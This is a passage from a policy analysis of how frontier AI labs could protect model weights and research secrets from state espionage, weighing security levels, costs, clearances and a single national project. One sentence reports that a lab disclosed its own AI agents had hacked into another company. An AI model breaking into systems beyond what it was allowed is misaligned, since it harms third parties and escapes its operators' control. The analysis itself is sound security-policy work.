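Measures that would slow research or change a lab's culture were highly controversial. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, people who wanted strict security and people who stressed its expense generally agreed that security was needed and that strict security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular organisation. The RAND team leaves that decision to the labs.

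### Are there only a few dozen people to protect?

Aschenbrenner is more optimistic. In Situational Awareness, he calls the secrets defensible because probably only a few dozen people need the full details of any one breakthrough. But a lab has many breakthroughs to protect. Suppose it has 20 important methods and 40 people know each one in detail. If the average researcher knows four of the methods, the lab has to watch 200 people, each of whom could give away four methods on average. That number is still manageable, and far smaller than the thousands who, by his account, had access to the most important secrets across the labs in 2024.

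He also accepts that more people need to know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, and sometimes that idea is what a rival most needs. A competent lab that learns which approach worked may be able to fill in the details itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that to use many techniques, labs have to share them widely with engineers and technical staff.

### Do trading firms keep comparable secrets?

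Aschenbrenner's best evidence that companies can protect ideas comes from quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to find profitable trades. He relies on several unnamed people's accounts of secrets that could be explained in an hour, and he does not say how often such secrets leak. A firm might also stay profitable after losing some secrets if it kept finding new ones.

The comparison with trading firms does show that short secrets don't always leak. Employees with good pay and strict contracts can apparently keep quiet. But secrecy is easier for trading firms in several ways.

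Companies that keep trade secrets are usually guarding them against other companies, which have no intelligence services and can be sued. RAND puts industrial espionage at OC3 on its scale of attacker capability, two classes below a state's top-priority operation. A lawsuit in an American court is also much less of a threat to a Chinese lab that hires an American researcher.

A stolen trading strategy also tends to lose value, because two firms exploiting the same pattern in prices compete away some of the profit. The victim may notice its returns falling. An AI method works just as well when two labs use it, so the thief has more to gain and the victim may see no sign of the theft.

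Finally, trading firms do not sell a product that shows customers what their methods can do, and few of their employees expect to publish. AI labs release models that rivals can study, and they hire from a field that values open discussion.

The comparison therefore supports Aschenbrenner's modest claim that companies could resist ordinary economic espionage, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could resist China's full effort.

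### Which measures need the state?

| Measure | Can a company do it alone? | What government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments and separate encryption keys | Yes | Experience of running them |
| Air-gapped networks, phone bans and exit searches | Yes | Testing by people who know how states attack |
| Limits on travel and remote work | Mostly, as terms of employment | Legal penalties for some violations |
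| On-site housing | Only if staff agree to it | Little, unless it can compel them |
| Vetting | In part, through commercial checks | Clearance investigations and intelligence records |
| Action against a foreign recruiter | No | Surveillance, arrest and expulsion |
| Punishment for leaks | Dismissal and lawsuits | Prosecution and prison |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add ten measures at ISL5, and only two clearly involve government: clearance for staff (or an equivalent check) and a building that meets the government's standards for SCIFs. They also warn that some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 may be impossible without government help, and that preparing for the top level can take years.

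A company could write most of the other rules into its contracts, but it might struggle to find people willing to sign them. A lab that required its researchers to live on site would probably lose some of them to a competitor that didn't, unless the government imposed the same rules on every lab.

The state's powers matter most outside working hours. A company can forbid a researcher from discussing her work at a party, but it can't tap her phone if it suspects that her new friend is a spy. The FBI can ask a court for permission to tap it, whether she works for a national project or a private lab.

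### What about secrets that people already know?

A centralized project would begin with valuable methods that many people outside it already knew. Some of them would be former lab employees who had refused its restrictions or failed the vetting. If the United States applied ISL5 strictly, the project would also exclude lab employees who are foreign nationals, including many of Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

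Rivals already try to hire researchers who know these ideas. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. The story is second-hand but plausible, since the names were public and emailing people is easy.

Merging the labs could also spread secrets further at first. Suppose three labs each have a method that 50 people know. If the project let all 150 work together freely, three times as many people would know each method. The project could prevent this by keeping each group's method secret from the others, but it would then lose much of the benefit of bringing them together.

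Former employees' knowledge loses value over time. If the project kept its new methods secret and improved them at the rate RAND reports, a rival relying on the knowledge of someone who had left two years earlier would need about eight times the project's computing power to match it. But some ideas, such as the transformer, stay useful much longer.

A government project could therefore protect future discoveries much better than existing ones, so its start date matters. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months and promptly leak them to China. That period has ended, and there is no public evidence that shows whether he was right. If he was, a project started now would be too late to protect some of the ideas he most wanted to keep from China.

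## What would that security cost in money, time and research speed?

Nobody appears to have published an itemised budget for either of RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5. The few public figures for SL5 are rough estimates, either tens of billions of dollars for dedicated sites or a third of an AI company's budget. Estimates of the time needed range from about one year to five. Slower research may be the most serious drawback, because rivals could overtake a project that slows down to protect its lead.

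### The published estimates

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, gave the best-known figure, "tens of billions in funding", in a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Under his plan, the government would start with small pilot centres that only run models, then build full-scale SL5 sites. It would own the sites, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo doesn't show how he reached the figure, or say how many sites it would pay for or whether it includes chips. If it does, the extra cost of security could be a small part of the total, because chips are usually the largest expense in an AI data centre.

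In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or division, though he said his estimate was not well calibrated. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on security at Anthropic. If he is right, a lab would have to raise its whole budget by half to keep its research spending unchanged.

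*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, estimates the time needed but not the money. In the scenario, a lab takes about 12 months to raise the security of its weights from SL3 to SL5, with the government treating the work as a top priority. Dean drew partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where most respondents expected the work to require government help and take more than six months.

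Dean's estimate of a year is for an easier target than it first seems. He counts weights as secure if the lab has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal them in under two months. If a rival made six such attempts in a year, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the lab would have a 74 per cent chance of stopping them all. Dean also assumes that very capable AI would help with the work. He expects protection for research secrets to take longer, reaching the top level only in 2028.

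| Source | Date | Basis | Estimate or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish | February 2024 | Personal guess | A third of an AI company's budget for SL5 |
| RAND | 2024 | Expert interviews | SL5 not yet possible; some measures may take years |
| Dean | April 2025 | Scenario and workshop polls | About 12 months from SL3 to SL5 for weights |
| IFP | 2025 | Not explained | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 sites |
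| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | Goal of the SL5 Task Force | SL5 available by 2028 or 2029 |
| RAND | August 2026 | Engineering design | SL5 centres that only run models can be built now |

None of these sources gives a separate cost for SL4. RAND (2024) says only that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next.

### A billion-dollar attacker

RAND allows its strongest class of attacker, OC5, a budget of $1 billion, which is small compared with what the largest technology companies spend. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of it is for AI data centres. One per cent of the total would be about seven times the attacker's budget.

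The companies can therefore afford much more security, but outspending the attacker would not guarantee success, because they have to guard every route to the weights and the attacker needs only one. The $1 billion also leaves out most of what a top intelligence service already has. RAND points out that once a state has paid to develop a method of attack, it can use it cheaply against many targets. The US Department of Defense alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

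Heavy spending on a technology doesn't protect it either. Jeffrey Ladish says the United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property alone, but China stole many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from them to others.

### What does a secure building cost?

Construction firms quote prices for SCIFs, but most SCIFs are offices. No one seems to have published a price for an AI data centre built to the same standard. Two government projects give a rough idea.

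In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US agencies. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its facilities for Top Secret, Secret and less sensitive work. That comes to at most about $38 billion per gigawatt. A few months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that an ordinary gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. The two figures may not count the same things, and Amazon's classified facilities may not meet SL5. Still, there is no sign in these figures that government security rules multiply the price of a data centre.

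The NSA's data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, shows the risk of delay. It cost about $1.5 billion and was designed to use 65 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest AI sites use now. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013 that repeated electrical failures had delayed its opening by about a year. A delay that long, even one unrelated to espionage, could use up an AGI project's whole lead.

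Guards and inspections also cost money every year. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires guards to answer an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. A remote site would need its own guards around the clock. The draft lets a lab choose which SCIF rules to apply, depending on which threats it is worried about. A lab worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys might need fewer rules than one also worried about sabotage or the theft of research methods.

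### Does SL5 really take five years?

Jeffrey Ladish helped spread the common claim that SL5 will take five years, a figure he took from RAND's work. He first said only that *some* of the necessary research and development might take as long as five years, adding that he did not know enough to judge whether this was true and hoped someone would prove it wrong. Later in the same talk, he shortened this to say that reaching SL5 could take five years. RAND is vaguer in its conclusions, writing that some of the efforts "may require years".

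Five years from Ladish's talk would be early 2029. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and don't expect them to work under SL5 rules until then. Their plan is to do the slow work early, so that a lab could switch to full SL5 within six months of deciding to. The speaker in *Security*, the talk published by FAR.AI, said the labs were not on track to have even that option.

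The estimates conflict less than they appear to, because they start from different points and cover different things. Dean's one-year forecast assumes that the lab has already reached SL3 and that government strongly backs the work. The data centres that RAND thinks could be built now would only run finished models.

### Upgrade or build anew?

A lab can improve some of its security without moving, by cutting the number of people with access to the weights, requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, limiting outgoing data and banning phones. IFP's proposal asks the government to study which existing public and private sites it could upgrade, which suggests that nobody yet has a good answer about which sites could reach SL5.

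The building is harder to change. The draft standard requires the walls, floor and ceiling of a secure area to form a continuous barrier, and it forbids windows unless safety codes require them. Thiergart and colleagues say that labs cannot add such capabilities at short notice. The same is true of security features inside the chips. IAPS says that including security from the start is also cheaper than adding it later.

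Closing a working data centre to upgrade it is expensive too. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of chips that will be out of date in five years. Leaving them idle for six months would waste about $1 billion of their value, as well as half a year of research. The lab could avoid this by building a secure site while it kept using the old one, but work at the old site would stay exposed in the meantime.

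Labs are spending heavily on data centres now, and each one they build without these features makes later security more expensive. This is the best argument for paying for some of SL5 before anyone is sure it is needed. IFP makes a similar case. Developing the tools doesn't slow research, because a lab loses speed only when it starts using them.

The labs may still not pay for it voluntarily. IFP points out that a company bears only part of the harm if an enemy tampers with its models. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the flaw would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

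### How much slower would research be?

No public study has measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a frontier lab. RAND expects SL4 to require far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3. SL5 puts security ahead of keeping the system running, so engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to diagnose a critical fault in the isolated network, even if that prolongs the outage.

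Some of the rules would slow researchers down every day, such as the ban on trying out new code beside the weights. Training across several sites could be slower still. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives the speculative example of sites exchanging updates once a day on physical drives. Today's clusters exchange them continuously over fast cables.

Living conditions could also drive people away. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. The scientists at Los Alamos accepted isolation during a world war, when no comparable private employers were bidding for them.

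Nevo replied to this kind of objection in the same article, saying that SL5 doesn't require a whole organisation to work in a SCIF and that such a rule would be "very, very far from what's actually being suggested". Most of a lab's work doesn't need direct access to the full weights of its best model, so only small groups would face the strictest conditions.

He is probably right about the weights. But the draft standard would put training, fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings in the restricted area, and these include much of a lab's most important work. More people know the research ideas than have access to the weights, so protecting the ideas would put more people under strict rules.

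A small restricted group can also delay everyone else. If a quarter of a project's time goes on steps that only this group can do, and security rules double the time those steps take, the whole project takes 25 per cent longer and runs at 80 per cent of its former speed, even if the rules apply to no one outside the group. An estimate based only on the number of people who work in a SCIF would miss most of this delay.

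### Waiting for clearances

AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or even years. In late 2024, the recruitment site ClearanceJobs reported that Top Secret clearances for contractors' staff were taking about eight months, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Waits vary considerably from year to year, so an AGI project could face a shorter one, especially if the president gave it priority.

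Background checks would be cheap compared with other AI spending. Even at $10,000 each, investigating 2,000 people would cost $20 million. But if nobody could work until they were cleared, an eight-month wait would use up two-thirds of a 12-month lead. A project could reduce the delay by starting with people who already hold clearances, granting temporary ones, or letting others do less sensitive work while they waited. However, few leading AI researchers hold clearances, and temporary ones involve less thorough checks.

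The labs could run their own checks, but employment law limits what they can ask and whom they can reject. IFP's proposal says that better screening may require exceptions to that law. It cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, as a precedent.

### Who could not be cleared?

Citizenship is a bigger obstacle than the wait. The US government gives full security clearances only to citizens. Foreigners with rare skills, including permanent residents, can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization, but it covers only specified material up to the Secret level. A Chinese-born researcher who has become an American citizen can be cleared, though investigators will look closely at relatives and other ties in China.

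An AGI project that followed these rules would exclude many of the field's best researchers. MacroPolo, a research project of the Paulson Institute, classed researchers as top-tier if a leading AI conference had accepted their work. In 2022, 47 per cent of these researchers had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Among those at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

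The data are several years old and record where people studied, which is an imperfect guide to where they were born and doesn't show their citizenship. Some of the 38 per cent have become Americans. Others came from China to an American university and are still on visas. A citizens-only project would therefore lose only part of the 38 per cent, but it would also lose Indians, Canadians, Europeans and others who had not been naturalised.

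The government could relax a rule that excluded foreigners. Such a rule would have kept the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs out of the Manhattan Project, but also many of the refugees and British scientists who made the bomb possible.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, the rocket engineer whom the United States deported, came from China in 1935 to study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then moved to the California Institute of Technology, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory there, and advised the American military on rockets. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American team and questioned Wernher von Braun, the designer of the V-2 missile.

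Qian had applied for American citizenship by 1950, when the government accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and took away his security clearance. He denied it, and no one proved that he had spied. Unable to do much of his work, he decided to visit China. The government detained him for about two weeks and kept him from leaving the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge of American secrets would go out of date. It let him go to China in 1955, around the time China released captured American airmen.

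Qian soon took charge of China's missile programme, and in 1966 China tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, a former senior Navy official, called the treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

After five years of delay, Qian's secrets were less useful, but he still had his skill and could train others. One case can't show how often such mistakes happen, and China also had Soviet help with its first missiles. But it shows that removing a suspect can give a rival more than the suspect would have stolen.

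### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to combat economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department counted the conviction of Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation, among the programme's successes. But prosecutors also charged university scientists with hiding their links to China on grant applications and other forms, often without accusing them of stealing anything.

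Several of these cases collapsed:

- **Anming Hu**, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, went on trial in 2021. The jury could not agree, and the judge later acquitted him.
- **Gang Chen**, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later.
- **Feng Tao**, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

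Other prosecutions succeeded. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese family background, of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme.

*MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases from the China Initiative in December 2021. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, though many of the others were in China or still awaiting trial. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the cases, but that the initiative had helped create a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

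In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues tried to measure the effect on scientists by surveying about 1,300 of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them. Even so, 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

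These answers are good evidence of fear, though worried people may have been more likely to reply. They are weaker evidence of departures, because many people think about leaving and then stay. In 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one. AI salaries are far higher than most academic ones, which may be one reason so few had left.

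The China Initiative probably did not cause an exodus from American AI. A clearance system would put more pressure on the same people, since it could shut them out of their jobs without a charge or a trial. It could also make them less willing to report a suspicious approach from a Chinese official, if they feared they would lose their clearance for reporting it. The government relied on that kind of cooperation to catch Xu.

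### When would the slowdown cancel the benefit?

The numbers in this example are invented to show how security and speed trade off. Suppose an American project is 12 months ahead of its rival and has 24 months of work left at its present speed. The rival has a 60 per cent chance of stealing the project's work, which would wipe out the lead. Stricter security would cut that chance to 20 per cent but slow the project.

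The calculation has two steps:

added months = 24 ÷ (1 − loss of speed) − 24

expected lead = (1 − chance of theft) × (12 − added months)

| Security | Loss of speed | Time to finish | Lead if nothing is stolen | Chance of theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0% | 24 months | 12 months | 60% | 4.8 months |
| Stricter | 10% | 26.7 months | 9.3 months | 20% | 7.5 months |
| Stricter | 20% | 30 months | 6 months | 20% | 4.8 months |
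| Stricter | 30% | 34.3 months | 1.7 months | 20% | 1.4 months |

Stricter security is clearly worth a 10 per cent loss of speed, the figure Aschenbrenner used to illustrate the labs' tragedy of the commons. At 20 per cent, the loss in the example of the small restricted group, the benefit only equals the loss. At 30 per cent, the project would do better to keep its present security and accept the risk.

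The break-even point depends heavily on how likely theft is in the first place:

| Chance of theft now | Chance with stricter security | Largest loss of speed worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 30% |
| 60% | 5% | 22% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | 14% |
| 30% | 20% | 6% |

If Harris and Harris are right that China has already penetrated every lab, the chance of theft is high and drastic measures could be worthwhile. If the labs have improved since then, the same measures might do more harm than good. The table also shows that most of the benefit comes from the first reductions in risk. Cutting the chance of theft from 60 to 20 per cent justifies a 20 per cent loss of speed, but cutting it all the way to 5 per cent justifies only slightly more. On these numbers, the last and most disruptive steps towards SL5 are therefore worth taking only if they slow research very little.

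The example probably overstates the value of security, because a theft rarely wipes out a whole lead. If theft erased only half the lead, the break-even point would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. But the example also leaves out any harm a rival could do with a stolen model besides catching up.

The project could also shorten the delay by applying the strict rules later. If it waited until only 12 months of work remained, a 20 per cent loss of speed would delay it by three months instead of six, but it would have to accept a higher risk during the first year. This makes the SL5 Task Force's plan attractive, because a lab that had prepared early could put off the slowdown until its work became valuable enough to justify it.

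Projects with the same expected lead can also differ in their chances of gaining enough time for safety work. At a 20 per cent loss of speed, the expected lead is 4.8 months with or without the stricter security. But the stricter project has an 80 per cent chance of a six-month lead, while the faster one has a 40 per cent chance of a 12-month lead and a 60 per cent chance of none. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of at least a year for safety work. Only the faster project has any chance of providing that, but if six months would be enough, the stricter project is twice as likely to succeed.

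## Would one government project be harder to rob than several protected companies?

Government could give separate companies much of the protection that people expect from a national project. To see what merging the labs would add, we need to compare one well-protected project with several well-protected companies, rather than with the labs as they are today.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the security of one project with that of several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they called a rough research note. They count AGI development as centralized when only one project does pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any one company and closer ties to government.

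They also see three ways centralizing could make theft easier. A rival might put more effort into attacking a national project than a company. It might also attack sooner, before the project's defences were ready. And the project might be bigger, which would give an attacker more people and buildings to exploit, even if there were fewer separate security systems.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that rivals would want them more, and that it is unclear which effect is larger. They think centralizing is more likely to stop less skilled thieves than to stop China, which is more skilled than most and would have the strongest new motive to steal. Their best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they have little confidence in this.

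### The argument under the post

Readers disputed the security analysis in comments under the post. One wrote that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects mean more people who can talk or spy. Hadshar replied that each project only has to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be. She expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and maybe SL5. She gave no evidence for this, and the critic gave none for the objection. The post says that its authors are not security experts.

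Another reader objected to the point about size, arguing that if total resources stay the same, a merged project should be easier to defend because it has one set of software to check instead of three. Hadshar answered with an example in which three labs have 100 employees each, but the government spends so heavily on beating China that the merged project has 1,000. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a spy in a given year, the chance of at least one spy over five years is about 14 per cent with 300 people and 39 per cent with 1,000.

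The reader is right about a simple merger. Hadshar's example is closer to the crash programme that many advocates want. However, the extra 700 people would add less risk if the project kept most of them away from its main secrets.

A third objection was that a bigger project would attract more thieves because its models were better, not because it was centralized. Hadshar partly agreed, but thought China would try harder to steal the models even if they were no better, because a national project would convince it that AGI mattered and that the United States meant to dominate.

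### One target or three

Suppose three companies each have a 20 per cent chance of losing their weights to a rival over some period, and these chances are independent. The rival gets nothing only if it fails three times:

chance that it robs at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 49%

A single project with the same defences as one of the companies would have a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights. Even with much weaker defences than any of them, it would be the safer arrangement as long as that chance stayed below 49 per cent.

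| Risk for each company | Two companies | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| 20% | 36% | 49% | 67% |
| 40% | 64% | 78% | 92% |

This is the best numerical argument for merging the labs. It is weaker if the companies share vulnerabilities, if some have more valuable secrets than others, or if the rival attacks the merged project harder.

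The companies share some weaknesses because they buy chips from the same few manufacturers and use much of the same software. Suppose the rival has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw in common equipment that gets it into all three companies, and each company's total risk is still 20 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is then about 37 per cent, compared with 49 per cent if the companies' risks were independent. If all the risk came from shared equipment, the chance would be 20 per cent, and a merged project using that equipment would be no safer.

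A recent case shows how a rival might approach the labs' suppliers. In October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The allegations against Megaspeed concern restricted chips reaching China rather than stolen designs. A national project would probably buy from Nvidia too, so it could be exposed to the same kind of approach.

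Some valuable material is also held outside the labs, so merging them would not stop its sale to rivals. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms are selling training data to Chinese labs and argues that the government could stop them under existing law.

**Unequal secrets.** A rival gains most by robbing the leader. Suppose the best company's model would save it 12 months, the second's eight and the third's four, and that it benefits only from the best model it steals. With a 20 per cent risk at each company, it can expect to save:

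0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 8 + 0.8² × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 4.2 months

A single project whose model was worth 12 months would do better only if its risk stayed below 35 per cent. If pooling the labs' chips and ideas made its model worth 15 months, its risk would have to stay below 28 per cent.

The case for separate companies can be even stronger for research methods. If each of the three companies has a different third of the valuable methods, the rival has a 0.8 per cent chance of stealing them all. A merged project would lose them all in one theft unless it kept them in separate compartments. But the companies' secrets are not fully separate, because staff move between companies.

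### If the rival puts everything into one attack

The 49 per cent figure assumes that the rival mounts three operations, one against each company. If the companies merge, the rival can aim all three at the new project. If each operation still has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 49 per cent, so merging does not reduce the risk.

In practice the second and third operations would probably add less than the first, because they might depend on the same flaw, and catching one spy would put the guards on alert for others. The risk would then be between 20 and 49 per cent. But if China responded to a national project by increasing its total effort, the risk could be higher than before.

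The next table shows the merged project's risk if every operation counts fully. Defences are "twice as strong" if the rival needs twice the effort for the same chance of success.

| Rival's total effort | Same defences as the companies | Twice as strong | Four times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49% | 28% | 15% |
| Doubled | 74% | 49% | 28% |
| Quadrupled | 93% | 74% | 49% |

Under these assumptions, the project is safer than the companies only if its defences improve by more than the rival's effort grows. The number of targets makes no difference. If government made all three companies' defences four times as strong and the rival's effort didn't change, the companies' combined risk would also be 15 per cent.

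Much depends on whether government can protect three companies as well as one project. It can share some protections with everyone at little extra cost, such as a secure building design, a fix for a software flaw or a warning about a recruiter. But each site needs its own guards, and engineers with security clearances are in limited supply, as are people who know how to test a network the way a state would attack it. This scarcity is a good reason to have fewer projects, though it may not be a reason to have only one.

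### How well protected are the labs now?

No lab appears to claim publicly that it could stop a top state's full effort to steal from it. When Anthropic tightened security for a new model in May 2025, it said the measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders.

In *Security*, a talk published that month, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures and that some labs were well below the rest. She stressed that this was her own estimate, and it is now about 18 months old, so the labs may have improved since.

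Differences in security between labs matter because a rival can choose the easiest target. If three companies have risks of theft of 5, 20 and 50 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is 62 per cent. A government standard that brought the worst company's risk down to 20 per cent would reduce that chance to 39 per cent without a merger. However, a rival that wanted the best model might not target the weakest lab.

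In the newest public case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in early October. Prosecutors allege that the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that the device was plugged into a USB port and wrapped in toilet paper. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that searches found similar components and photographs of other parts of the offices, including a second room used for sensitive meetings. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan.

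These are allegations, and officials have not publicly tied them to a foreign state. If they are true, an employee got a crude bug into a room where executives discussed unpublished research. A citizens-only rule would have kept him out, but regularly searching meeting rooms would be a far cheaper precaution.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had hacked into the technology company Hugging Face, Mint reports. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights in the incident, but a lab whose agents can break into another company may also struggle to stop a thief from sending data out.

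Wiblin goes further and thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, China may have fuller access to frontier models than the US government does. This is his judgement rather than a report of a known theft.

### What has the government done so far?

Federal policy in 2026 has mostly relied on cooperation. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to work with the private sector to strengthen AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes a classified process for testing models and a voluntary arrangement that could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order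 Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any power to require licences for AI models.

Giving officials early access to a model could help them learn what it can do and how badly a rival would want it. It could also give a thief another place to steal the model from if testers receive the weights, rather than only sending questions to a model that stays at the lab. Outsiders can't judge the arrangements well. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration had still not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

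The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, does very little about theft. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave
- an internal team to check that the controls work
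- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

The accord's published wording, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, lists cybersecurity among the areas to monitor, but the concern is what the models might do to others. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". None of the four commitments mentions spies, stolen weights or research secrets.

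An auditor checking the other controls might notice that the weights are poorly protected, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft did not, although labs run some of their models in those two companies' data centres.

Later measures address the problem more directly. Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, will review how companies and agencies report breaches and hacks, and recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. After its first meeting, Clayton told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities". The force has set up committees on incident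 reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force, covered in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its job includes preventing foreign states and people working for them from compromising American AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "American innovators" would continue to develop the technology, so the department evidently expects to protect private companies.

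The clearest legal duty to prevent theft comes from a state law. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* reports that, from 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. The law requires safeguards but does not require that they be able to stop China, and a state government has no intelligence service to test whether they could.

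Some people want the federal government to do much more. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the labs' security is a national security responsibility that should not be left to private business decisions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government define levels of hazard, set the safeguards for each and put independent examiners inside the companies. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. It mainly addresses dangerous models, but such examiners could also check who had access to the weights.

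### Does the state have to own what it protects?

Only the state can grant security clearances, run an intelligence service or send a spy to prison. It already uses all these powers on behalf of private companies:

| What the state supplies | How a private lab can get it | What ownership might add |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Staff apply through a government contract | Control over who is hired |
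| Intelligence warnings | Officials brief cleared employees | Fewer people to brief |
| Investigation and arrest | The FBI works with the company | Easier access to staff and records |
| Criminal penalties | Secrecy law covers contractors' staff | Very little |
| Tests by intelligence agencies | A contract or a legal requirement | No need to negotiate access |
| An end to public access | A law, or a contract that pays for secret work | Direct control over release |

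Of the first five points, warnings may be the best argument for a single project. An agency that learns of a Chinese operation may have only one source inside it, and each company it warns could leak the warning and expose that source. A government that owned the project could also give orders faster than one that only regulated companies. But these are arguments for having few, closely supervised labs, and the government could supervise several.

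Thiergart thinks industry and government will have to work together to reach SL5, though not to reach SL4 or below. But she thinks the government's slow clearances and strict compartments would not suit labs that depend on foreign staff and fast research. A national project would face the same difficulties. She suggests giving labs that reach high security levels cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, and having the intelligence agencies test the labs' defences.

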